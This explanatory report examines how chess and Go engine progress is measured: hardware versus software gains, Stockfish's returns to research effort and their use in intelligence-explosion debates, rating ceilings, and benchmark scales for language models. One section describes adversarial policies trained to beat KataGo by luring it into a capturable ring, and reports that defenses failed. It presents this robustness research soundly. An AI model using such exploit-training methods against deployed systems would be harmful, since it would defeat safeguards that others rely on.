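A longer gap was harder to measure. Rebel 6, from the mid-1990s, lost all 1,000 games of a first match with Stockfish 14, which showed only that the difference was enormous. Hippke then ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13, and Rebel's best results were 18 draws, all with White. That put it 941 rating points behind, with a margin of error of 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630, so Rebel's rating on a modern computer would be 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hippke attributed those 274 points (23% of the total gain)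 to hardware and the other 941 (77%) to software.

The 941-point figure for software is reliable because both programs ran on the same machine, but the 274-point figure for hardware is not. Judging by the speeds Hippke lists, the server was about 200 times faster than the Pentium. But Rebel had only about two seconds per move on the server, while its old rating came from SSDF games with three minutes per move, so it had only two or three times as much computing per move as in the 1990s. In a match at tournament speed, hardware would probably have accounted for a larger share of the gain. The 274 points also compare an SSDF rating with a CCRL one, so part of the gain may come from differences between the two rating lists.

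Hardware's share of the gain falls from about 50% over ten years to 22% over 25, which Hippke attributes to diminishing returns. An old program gains less from each further doubling of computing power, so over longer periods a larger share of the gain has to come from new software. This reasoning is right in principle, but the two percentages are too unreliable to confirm it.

The most lopsided result comes from *The future of computer chess* (Czub, syzygy, Kaan and others, 2025), a debate on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. Fruit 2.1, a strong program from June 2005, played a development version of Stockfish from April 2020. Both ran on one core of the same modern computer, and Stockfish won easily even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. The programmer Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, estimates that a single core became less than ten times faster over those 15 years.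 The software gain was therefore equivalent to more than ten doublings of speed, and the hardware gain, by his estimate, to at most three and a third, so software accounts for at least three quarters of the combined progress.

Christopher Whittington, another programmer, objected that hardware had made most of the new software possible, because larger memories and much faster searches allowed methods that nobody could have used before. De Man replied that the 2020 version of Stockfish would run perfectly well on a computer from 2005, when half a gigabyte of memory was ordinary. But he agreed that programmers had needed the internet, and computers fast enough to test each change in a great many quick games.

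De Man is right that a 2005 computer could have run the better program, but that doesn't show that anyone could have written it in 2005. John Kominek, who took part in the same discussion, notes that the Stockfish team develops the program on what is effectively a supercomputer, although most people run it on laptops and phones. He thinks hardware and software progress form a causal loop, so nobody can fully separate their effects. Matches on equal hardware measure how much better the software became, including improvements that programmers could find only because they had faster computers.

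### The level of play changes the answer

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano proposes dividing progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The last part exists because programmers design for the machines they have. Much of a new program's advantage may come from methods that help only with a lot of computing and would have been of little use in 1995.

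Christiano suggested two matches and offered a prize of up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well. In the first, the old program plays on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was built for. In the second, the new program plays on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old program needs to catch up. This measures the same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger computers. In Christiano's example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would then be 100 times better at the old level of play and 10,000 times better at the new one, and adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100.

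Nobody has run exactly this pair of matches with Rebel and Stockfish, but Hippke's results allow a rough version.

| Level of play | Advantage of the new software | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium | About 80 times less computing | Estimate from Stockfish 8's node counts |
| Rebel 6 on a modern laptop, 21 seconds per move | 800 times less computing | Games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 |
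| Stockfish 13 on a modern server | Rebel 6 needs about 50,000 times more computing | Projection at 60 points per doubling |

The first row compares two node counts. Stockfish 8, searching 17,000 nodes per move, has about the same rating as Rebel had on its Pentium. By Hippke's speeds, Stockfish 8 could have searched about 1.3 million nodes in three minutes on that Pentium. The second row comes from a measurement, in which Stockfish 13 matched Rebel with 0.026 seconds per move. The last row gives the number of doublings Rebel would need to make up 941 points. It would need almost 16 at the 60 points per doubling that the Deep Blue team assumed, but the real number is probably much higher, because Rebel would gain less from each one.

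Even if every row is off by a factor of three, the advantage of new software still depends on the level of play. This explains much of the conflict between the published estimates. Thompson and colleagues' regression counts adaptation as part of computing, because it happened as computers became more powerful. In a match on modern hardware, adaptation counts as part of software, because the new program has it and the old one doesn't. Both methods are legitimate, but the regression's share for computing and the match's share for software can add up to well over 100% because both include adaptation.

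There is also good evidence of improvement that isn't just adaptation. Kominek played five versions of Stockfish at fixed numbers of nodes per move, using shuffled starting positions, and calibrated the results to CCRL's scale. Newer versions were far stronger even at about 65,000 nodes per move, far fewer than any of them could search on the computers of their day. The largest gain from a single doubling of nodes rose with each version, from 100 points for Stockfish 1.3.1 to 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. Better programs therefore gained more from a faster computer, at least at low node counts. Kominek concludes that software contributed much more than speed over the history of Stockfish. He adds that a newer version does about twice as much work per node, and that fixed node counts ignore how well a program manages its time. Neither would come close to accounting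 for the differences he found.

### Computing hidden in the network

The gain from Stockfish's biggest single change of recent years is harder to attribute. In August 2020 the program gained a second way of evaluating positions, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the evaluation had until then combined chess concepts that experts wrote by hand and tuned through test games. NNUE takes in basic facts, such as where the pieces stand, and returns a value for the position. The developers train it on millions of positions that a program has already evaluated with a moderately deep search, so it learns to estimate the result of such a search immediately. Stockfish still searches with alpha-beta pruning.

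Neural networks are usually too slow for a search that examines millions of positions per second. NNUE avoids most of the work because a typical move changes only one or two pieces. The program keeps the results of its last calculation and updates only the parts of the network the move affects, which an ordinary processor can do quickly. The idea came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

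In the team's tests, the network added 93 points in 60,000 very fast games on one processor thread and 89 points in 40,000 slower games on eight. It did so even though the new version examined only about half as many positions per second as the old one, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The networks then kept improving. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the Lichess post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*, the handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time the team removed it in August 2023.

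The slower search also affects Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. At Christiano's request, he ran the reverse test, giving the new version less computing until the two were equal. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with 0.375 million nodes per move against 10 million, a factor of about 27. This is close to the factor of 32, or five doublings, that Stockfish 3 needed to match Stockfish 13, so adaptation would account for almost none of the five doublings. If each of Stockfish 13's nodes takes twice as long, however, the factor in computing time is only about 13, and adaptation accounts for a bit more than one of them. The test used only ten games, so either reading is possible.

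Programs built around larger networks depend more on modern hardware. Hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need half as much computing to reach the same rating. Some old machines could not hold a large network in memory.

By the usual test, NNUE is pure software progress, because it made Stockfish stronger on the same computer. But training the network also took computing, which a match between old and new versions doesn't measure. The omission may not distort the chess comparisons much, because Stockfish's network is small and people had been tuning handwritten evaluations by computer for years. The match against Fruit used a version of Stockfish from before NNUE, so it involved no network training.

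In Go the omission is far larger. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns mainly by playing itself, like AlphaZero. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that it holds a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server using a single processor core and only one playout per move. With one playout, the program does essentially no looking ahead; it evaluates the current position once and plays the move its network rates highest. The commenter adds that older programs can't reach this rank even on large clusters. That is probably too strong, since Zen reached 5 dan on a different server in 2011, but Zen needed 26 cores and a full search.

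KataGo's software would appear thousands of times better than Zen's if we counted only the compute used during play. Much of that advantage comes from computing done beforehand, in training. When KataGo plays a move after one playout, it draws on all the searches its network learned from, while Zen had to do nearly all of its searching during the game.

Extra training can look like a large improvement in software. In Hex, Jones found that a program trained with ten times the computing needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. If someone trained the same program twice, the second time with ten times the computing, and played the two versions against each other on one computer, the second would seem to have a compute-equivalent gain of about 15, even though the algorithm was the same.

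The commenter goes further and attributes most of the improvement in Go to hardware that made neural networks practical, arguing that the underlying algorithms are old. This underrates AlphaGo's value network and AlphaGo Zero's method of learning from its own searches, which were both real advances. Christiano replied that researchers also find better network designs and training methods, and that these count as software progress. An equal-hardware match can't separate the effects of these improvements from those of a larger training budget.

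For that reason, Christiano wanted his experiment to exclude any knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old program's developers had available. This covers trained networks, opening books, and endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The largest set of tables takes up 140 terabytes, and Hippke estimates that they add about 50 rating points. They are easy to leave out of a chess match, and Hippke played his without them. KataGo would not be worth testing without its training, so a fair comparison with Zen would have to retrain it on the computers of 2011.

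## What research effort bought in chess

Matches between old and new programs measure how much the software improved, but not how much work the improvement took. A steady rise in ratings could come from a team of constant size or from one that doubles every few years. If each gain takes more research than the last, progress will slow unless effort keeps growing. Grace noted in 2013 that effort is harder to measure than results. Even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders don't know how many hours the author spends on it or how many of the ideas came from other people. Stockfish is an exception, because its developers test their changes in public.

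### The law of motion

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, analyzed Stockfish's record with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency. If a new version plays as well as the original with a quarter of the computing power, A has risen from 1 to 4. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and I is the research input at that moment. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

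The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When efficiency doubles, growth slows by a factor of 2^β unless the research input rises. Keeping the same growth rate requires 2^(1/r) times as much input, or twice as much when r is 1.

That value becomes a threshold if research input grows in step with the software. This could happen if AI systems did the research themselves, since doubling their efficiency would let twice as many copies run on the same computers. Replacing I with cA, where c is a constant, gives

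(1/A) × dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, the exponent λ − β is positive, so growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so growth slows but never stops.

The research group Forethought gives an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks and progress is accelerating.

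### Stockfish's tests

When a developer proposes a change to Stockfish, a public platform called Fishtest plays the changed program against the current one in thousands of games on many people's computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. To estimate efficiency, they took 255 data points from the Stockfish team's Elo measurements, starting in 2013, and converted a gain of ΔE rating points into an efficiency factor of e^(ΔE/143), so each doubling of efficiency corresponds to 99 points. They then fitted a version of the law that allows for random variation and sudden jumps.

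| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Doubling efficiency slows growth by 28% if testing stays the same |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the tests per day speeds growth by 31% |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Each doubling of efficiency takes 2.3 times as many tests per day to keep the same growth rate |

On these figures, improving Stockfish got harder. But the 95% range for r is roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so the data don't rule out a value above 1. If research input grows in step with software, the central estimate implies that each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6% longer than the one before.

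### Why dividing growth rates misleads

A common shortcut is to estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its daily tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and far above the threshold.

The shortcut is accurate once both quantities have grown at constant rates for long enough to reach a balance, but it can fail otherwise. If the number of daily tests had never changed, for example, developers would still have found improvements. Efficiency would have grown while the input did not, so the shortcut would give an infinite r even if each improvement was much harder to find than the last. Stockfish was already being tested heavily near the start of the record, and much of its progress came from the amount of testing rather than the growth in it. Erdil and colleagues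 show that the error disappears if the input rises steadily and λ is large enough, but Stockfish's λ is small.

If daily tests kept growing by 23% a year, the fitted law, with an r of 0.825, predicts that efficiency growth would slow from 55% a year and eventually settle at about 19%. By the same conversion, 55% a year is about 79 Elo points, which matches the team's own tests of versions 3 to 13. Since Stockfish 15, those tests have shown gains of at most 42 points a year, or about 29%. This slowdown is in the direction the law predicts, but more frequent draws between strong versions could also have caused it.

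### Weaknesses of the estimate

The evidence that testing effort affects progress at all is statistically significant but modest. Erdil and colleagues rejected a model in which effort makes no difference (λ = 0) in favor of their own, with a p-value of 0.004. They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and checked them against the rest. The model with effort did better by 2.79 nats, meaning it made the remaining data about 16 times as likely. They accept that additional controls or a different model could overturn the result.

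The method worked better for chess than for the US economy, where it could not show that research effort mattered. US research and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. A similar problem affects Thompson and colleagues' regression of chess ratings on computing. Daily testing of Stockfish was much less correlated with its efficiency, so λ and β can be estimated separately.

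The adoption of NNUE in 2020 caused a jump that strongly affects the fit. Simulations of the fitted model rarely produce one as large. Erdil and colleagues put it in the first 80% of the data because otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on which model allowed for bigger jumps. The input measure is also incomplete, because Fishtest has no record of the work on shogi programs that led to NNUE. A broader measure, such as the number of researchers working on game programs worldwide, would include that work but also a great deal that never helped Stockfish.

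A count of tests also treats very different amounts of work as equal. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025), one small change to the search passed its first, fast test only after 141,120 games. Some work done outside Fishtest hardly shows up in the count. In *YATT*, a discussion on TalkChess, a programmer describes using a language model to generate roughly 500 changes to Stockfish, screening them on a separate system, and submitting the successful ones to Fishtest. A few passed the fast test there, and one later passed the slower test. The number of daily tests also depends on how many computers are available, so λ partly measures the returns to computing, not just to programmers' ideas.

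Developers may also adjust their effort to how easy they expect progress to be. The fit overstates the value of testing if they run more tests when gains would have come easily anyway, and understates it if they run more when progress is hard. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes effort but has no other effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none that was suitable.

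The conversion from Elo to efficiency may be the biggest weakness, because r depends directly on it. If a doubling of speed is worth 60 points, as the Deep Blue team assumed, rather than 99, the same Elo gains represent 1.65 times as many doublings of efficiency. This divides β by 1.65, leaves λ unchanged, and raises r to 1.36. The estimate of r is above 1 if a doubling is worth less than about 82 points.

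One direct measurement supports the opposite correction. The formula converts the team's 631-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 into an efficiency gain of about 80 times, but Hippke's games between them showed a gain of only 32 times. Rescaling efficiency to fit his result would lower r to about 0.65. However, his games were very fast, and the value of a doubling varies widely with the amount of search, so neither correction is clearly right. The standard error of 0.15 includes none of this uncertainty. The finding that improvements got harder to find is much more secure than the finding that r is below 1, because changing the conversion rescales β but cannot make it zero or negative.

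### Did open-source engines speed up progress?

A daily count of tests also misses ideas that programmers take from each other. Many people in computer chess believe that progress sped up once programmers published the code of strong programs. Grace quotes Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated program in 2013. He said Stockfish inspired the way Houdini uses several processors, and he credited IPPOLIT, another open-source program, for many of Houdini's search and evaluation techniques. Twenty years earlier, Houdart said, a programmer had to invent every part of an engine from scratch.

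Grace could not find this effect in the ratings, which showed no progress after the 2008 jump. Rybka's code was not public, so that jump did not come from an open-source program. Houdart's experience could still be typical if shared code mainly helps new programs catch up with the leaders. That would raise the general standard without raising the top rating any faster.

Later ratings make a modest speedup in software progress more plausible. Software probably accounted for about 22 of the 50 points a year in Grace's long-run trend, and for 36 at most. On CCRL's list, where hardware is held roughly constant, the best program gained about 37 points a year between 2006 and 2013, and Stockfish gained 43 a year between 2010 and 2022. Software may therefore have improved faster after open-source engines became common, while slower gains from hardware kept the change from showing in the overall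 trend.

This is weak evidence, because it compares different rating lists and Stockfish was still catching up with Rybka in 2010. Besides sharing code, programmers gained faster computers for testing, and Fishtest let them try far more ideas, so the ratings alone don't show how much each change contributed.

### How later work uses the chess estimate

The estimate has drawn attention mainly because of the debate over whether AI systems that improve their own software could set off an "intelligence explosion," in which progress keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the chess result "weak evidence" against such an outcome, if AI research resembles the work of improving chess programs. The study's central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver, but Epoch AI gives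 chess the most weight because each of the other estimates rests on a single average growth rate.

Other researchers have given chess less weight. Forethought lists it at 0.8 but considers image recognition, at 1.4, more relevant to advanced AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes returns of 1.25 and cites computer vision and computer chess as examples. Citing the two together obscures that the chess estimate is a third lower than 1.25 and below the threshold.

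More recent estimates leave out chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, with only one of the three 90% ranges wholly above 1. If research input grew in step with software, then after nine doublings of efficiency progress would be more than ten times faster with the average exponents from those fields, but about 40% slower with the chess exponents.

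An r above 1 might not be enough if research also needs computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that accounting for this could cut their estimates to about a third, which would put all of them below 1. In chess, for example, a more efficient Stockfish doesn't automatically let Fishtest run more tests, because the tests use set time limits. If the number of computers stayed fixed, automated programmers could propose far more changes, but testing them all would require shorter games or fewer games per change.

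*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a broader condition, under which progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the product of three factors is above 1. The factors are the returns to research, how strongly better software raises AI capabilities, and how strongly better capabilities raise research effort. With the chess value of 0.825 for returns to research, the other two factors would have to multiply to more than 1.21.

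So far, AI assistance has not visibly changed Stockfish's rate of improvement. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined seven long records of algorithmic efficiency, including Stockfish's. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, even though two of the other six already include improvements that language models helped to find.

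## Whether the ratings are nearing a ceiling

The top of some chess rating lists, including the SSDF's, has looked almost flat in recent years. There are several possible reasons for a curve like this. Programs may be close to perfect play, which nobody can improve on. They may still be getting better but drawing so many games that their scores barely change. If the opponents are people, the programs may already be winning nearly every game. Or programmers may simply be finding fewer improvements. (A single program also gains less from each doubling of its computing, but that alone doesn't stop its successors from improving.)

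### The rating of perfect play

On paper, Elo ratings have no maximum. In practice chess and Go do limit them, because each position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. Regan describes a near-universal belief that chess is a draw from the starting position, as other researchers have proved for checkers. A perfect player would still fail to beat weaker opponents every time, and the points they took from it would hold its rating down. If a program rated R can score at least a share s of the points against any opponent whatsoever, then no opponent can earn a rating from their games higher than

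R + 400 log₁₀((1 − s)/s)

Regan has used this argument several times, with different values of s. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), he supposed that a player rated 2,800, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against anyone. That is 1% of the points, which puts the limit at 3,598. In *truth from zero* (2017), he assumed that slightly randomized versions of the best programs could score 10% to 15%. Stockfish's TCEC rating was then 3,226, which put the limit between 3,527 and 3,608. His University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, raise the share to 25% for Stockfish 17 and suggest a rating of 3,500 to 4,000 for perfect play.

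The table applies the formula to Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3,652 in April 2026, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues report. The last column shows how long programs would take to reach the limit if they gained 40 points a year.

| Stockfish's assumed share against any opponent | Highest possible rating | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,843 | 5 |
| 10% | 4,034 | 10 |
| 1% | 4,450 | 20 |

If Regan's latest assumption is right, the six-decade rise in chess ratings must start to flatten by about 2031. The assumption is hard to test because nobody can run a program against every possible opponent. Stockfish took well over 25% of the points against AlphaZero in 2017 by drawing almost three quarters of their games, but that result covers only one opponent.

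A perfect player would not necessarily reach the limit either, because players that never make a losing move can have quite different ratings. One that chose at random among moves that keep the draw would often drift into passive positions that Stockfish could hold easily, and might be rated only slightly above Stockfish. One that also set its opponents difficult problems would score higher.

Regan's other method uses the quality of moves. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had a strong program judge the moves in human games and fitted a model of how players at each rating choose among good and bad moves. The 2012 version reduces this to a straight line:

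rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

The error is measured in pawns per move and scaled down when one side is well ahead. Players rated 2,700 had an average error of 0.057, compared with 0.088 for players rated 2,200. A player with no error would be rated 3,571.

That extends a line fitted to 500 points of human skill by almost 900 points, and later attempts gave very different answers. In *when data serves turkey* (2016), Regan got a limit of at most 3,200, although CCRL already rated the two programs that had judged the moves at 3,337 and 3,354. In *a strange horizon* (2019), a curve fit much better than a straight line after more weak players were added to the data. In the 2025 notes, one measure of error puts perfect play at 3,193, while extrapolating the rate at which players choose the computer's first choice to 100% gives a rating above 5,000. Even strong programs agree on the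 best move only about 75% of the time, so 100% agreement is a strange way to define perfect play.

The 2025 notes also explain that this method can't settle the matter because the program judging the moves plays at a strength of only about 3,100 to 3,200 and can't reliably recognize better play. The same problem can produce a false plateau. Regan's ratings by move quality put the chess machine Hydra at 3,160 in a 2005 match and the 2015 computer world champion, Jonny, at 2,970, although programs on ordinary rating lists improved by hundreds of points in that decade.

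Stockfish's 3,652 doesn't prove that it has passed Regan's older limits, because he considers TCEC ratings closer to the human scale than CCRL's. Pohl (2026), in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, calls his numbers "Celo," for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings stopped being possible once programs became superhuman. His list had a development version of Stockfish at 3,876 in January 2026. The draw argument is the better of Regan's two methods, but it gives the rating of perfect play only as a distance above a particular program on a particular list.

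### What draws do to a rating gap

Suppose two programs play 100 games, with 96 draws and 4 wins for the same program. The winner scores 4 + 48 = 52 points, so the rating gap is

400 log₁₀(52/48) ≈ 14 points

The winner took four games and drew the other 96, which puts it 14 rating points ahead, or about four months of progress at the historical rate. The result could be luck, since one of two equal programs would win all four decisive games one time in eight. But if the winner kept this up for 10,000 games, winning 400 and drawing the rest, it would clearly be the better program, and the gap would still be 14 points.

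Elo works as intended here, since a 14-point lead correctly predicts a score of 52%, but the score has become a poor guide to skill. If a share d of the games are draws, even a program that wins all the rest can lead by at most 400 log₁₀((2 − d)/d) points, which is 191 points when half the games are draws.

Two tests with the same set of openings, called HERT, show how draws limit the rating gap a match can measure. In 2017, gogamoga, in *Stockfish Dev vs Stockfish 8 (1 Year anniversary)*, played Stockfish 8 against a version about a year newer. The newer version gained 36 points, and 76.8% of the 1,000 games were draws. If it had won every other game, it would have gained 82 points. Uski, in *Stockfish 17.1*, later played versions 17 and 17.1 against each other and got 391 draws in 400 games, so the gap could not have been larger than 8 points. The older version won the match, by seven wins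 to two. The computers and time limits also differed, and the versions in the second test were probably closer in strength, but with so many draws the second match could not have shown a 36-point gain.

### Unbalanced openings and scoring by pairs

Testers responded by starting games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. The best positions are on the border between a win and a draw, where a small difference in skill can decide the result. The two programs play each position twice, swapping colors, so neither benefits overall. Pohl uses openings that give White an advantage of about 1.2 to 1.3 pawns. In his 120,000 games between 16 of the strongest programs, draws fell to 49.5%, while White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%.

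With these openings, the best result the stronger program can usually get from a pair of games is a win with White and a draw with Black. If it won every pair by 1½ to ½, it would score 75% and lead by 191 rating points, no matter how much better it was. In *Stockfish +9 Elo patch just after release*, the Stockfish developer Michael Chaly calls this a "soft ceiling" in tests against Stockfish 15.

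Another remedy is to score each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss. NextChessMove, which tests development versions of Stockfish, scored one set of 20,000 games from unbalanced openings both ways. The new version was 106 points stronger when scored by individual games and 232 points stronger when scored by pairs. It won both games in only 86 of the 10,000 pairs, but scored more than its opponent in 6,154.

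Part of that increase is arithmetic. In the 100-game example, suppose the four wins fall in four different pairs. The winner then has 4 wins and 46 draws in 50 pairs, which is a score of 54% and a gap of 28 points, twice the original 14. The margin of error also doubles, so the wider gap is no stronger evidence that the winner is better. Scoring by pairs does help when the openings are unbalanced, because many wins go to whichever program has White and cancel out within the pair. Pohl found that it made the gaps 2 to 2.5 times wider but the margins of error only 1.4 times wider. Pair ratings therefore separate programs better, but they can't be used to extend a graph of ordinary Elo ratings.

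Pairs can also show whether programs play perfectly. Two perfect players would tie every pair, because they would get the same result from a given position whichever of them had White. In Pohl's tournament, 61% of the 60,000 pairs were not tied, so in each of those at least one program must have made a mistake that changed the result. A tied pair doesn't show that both programs played perfectly, since both may have made the same mistake. The best programs can therefore look nearly perfect from ordinary openings and still make many mistakes that change the result in harder positions.

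### Is Stockfish improving more slowly?

The developers' own tests show little sign of a slowdown, though such tests tend to exaggerate gains.

| Versions compared | Largest Elo gain reported | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 over 15 | 50 | Up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17.1 over 17 | 20 | Close to 2 |
| Stockfish 18 over 17 | 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 over 18 | 44 | More than 3 |

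Version 18 came out about 17 months after version 17. Version 19 followed about eight months later with almost the same gain, so on these figures the pace of improvement increased.

Other tests can show almost no gain for the same programs. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's rating list, puts Stockfish 18 only 3 points above Stockfish 17 when games start from strong openings, with 73% of the leading versions' games drawn. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 scored 50.7% against Leela Chess Zero over 3,000 games run by Schröder, a lead of about 5 points, and 73% of the games were again drawn. CCRL's ratings in April 2026 had Stockfish 208 points ahead of Leela, which predicts a score of 77%. Leela's strength depends heavily on its hardware and network, so it may have differed between the two sets of results.

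Real pauses in progress also happen. In *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, Uski compared Stockfish 17.1, from March 2025, with a development version from the end of August and found no improvement. His 400 games could easily have missed a gain of 20 points, but he cites two much larger tests that also showed no improvement. By January 2026, the latest development version was 22 points above 17.1 on Pohl's list, so progress had not ended in August.

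### When the opponents are people

Matches against humans stopped being a useful test of chess programs long ago. Kramnik drew a match 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½. In 2009 a program running on a phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against people.

Once a chess program scores nearly every point against the best human players, further progress hardly shows in games against people. Only 13 people have ever been rated 2,800 or higher, according to University at Buffalo course notes. If we treat human and computer ratings as one scale, a program rated 3,600 should score 98.4% against a player at Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882. A program rated 3,800 should score 99.5%, or about one extra point in 100 games. But the 3,800 program should score 76% against the 3,600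 program.

Old programs become useless as opponents in the same way. Tang and colleagues expect the original Stockfish to win none of 100 games against Stockfish 18. By the Elo formula, it would score less than half a point, the value of one draw.

### Strong programs with a blind spot

A rating also averages over opponents, so it can hide a weakness that ordinary opponents never find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

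The resulting program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer prevent the capture. More search helped only a little, and KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move.

The attacking program beats KataGo but plays ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. Those amateurs have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, because the attacker would have to be rated about 600 points above KataGo and also below the amateurs. KataGo's high rating is accurate for the opponents it usually meets, but it would fall if the attacker and many programs like it joined the rating pool, even if KataGo played exactly as before.

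Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick, which doesn't depend on a memorized sequence of moves, and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. His result casts doubt on Regan's estimate of perfect play in chess, which assumes that a top program with a little randomness can score a quarter of the points against any opponent. A similar assumption about KataGo would have looked safe in 2021. Chess programs may not have a weakness this severe, and their frequent draws give them some protection, but results against normal opponents can't rule one out.

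The attack proved difficult to defend against. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring positions to its training, and the strengthened version resisted the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker beat it 91% of the time. Repeated rounds of training, in which KataGo learned from each new attacker, reduced the figure to 81%. A Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer, still lost 78% of its games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs learned to handle particular examples without fully learning the general idea, which most human players grasp once they have seen the attack.

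### Looking for the S-curve

An S-curve rises slowly, speeds up, and then levels off near a limit. Programs' scores against the best humans follow one almost automatically, because the Elo formula turns a steady rise in rating into an S-shaped rise in expected score. A better test for a ceiling is whether ratings among programs are leveling off too.

Chess ratings must eventually near a ceiling if the draw argument is even roughly right. Fogelson and colleagues class performance in games among the measures on which a developer with faster-growing computing keeps its lead indefinitely. They also prove that such leads shrink toward zero on any measure with a maximum. Perfect play would give Elo a maximum, so their classification of games can hold only while programs are well short of perfect play. AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound to chess performance, and there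 is still no reliable figure for one.

Chess ratings up to 2026 don't yet show the flattening at the top of an S-curve. The flattest results come from long games and ordinary openings, where draws would hide continued improvement. Tests with unbalanced openings still distinguish new versions from old ones. The evidence for an S-curve would be stronger if several successive versions showed shrinking gains in openings that produce many decisive games, while developers tested as much as before. A rising share of tied game pairs between the best programs would strengthen the case that gains were shrinking because the programs were nearing perfect play. A five-month pause in 2025 is much weaker evidence.

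Under the usual rules, Go has no draws to compress the rating gaps, and Regan expects its ceiling to be higher than that of chess because games are longer and a tiny difference decides who wins. But DeepMind's ratings end with AlphaGo Zero in 2017, shortly after the period of fastest improvement, so they can't show whether a plateau followed. KataGo's losses show that a program can be much stronger than every human and still be far from perfect play.

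## Elo-like scales for general-purpose models

General-purpose models such as large language models have no rating list like the SSDF's, which has put chess programs on one scale for four decades. Researchers mostly test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. A benchmark can't separate two models that both score near the bottom or near the top, and new models tend to pass through the useful range quickly. Tracking progress over a long period requires either combining many benchmarks into one scale or having models compete against each other.

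### One ability number from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI keeps that scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then finds the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores with the formula

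score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

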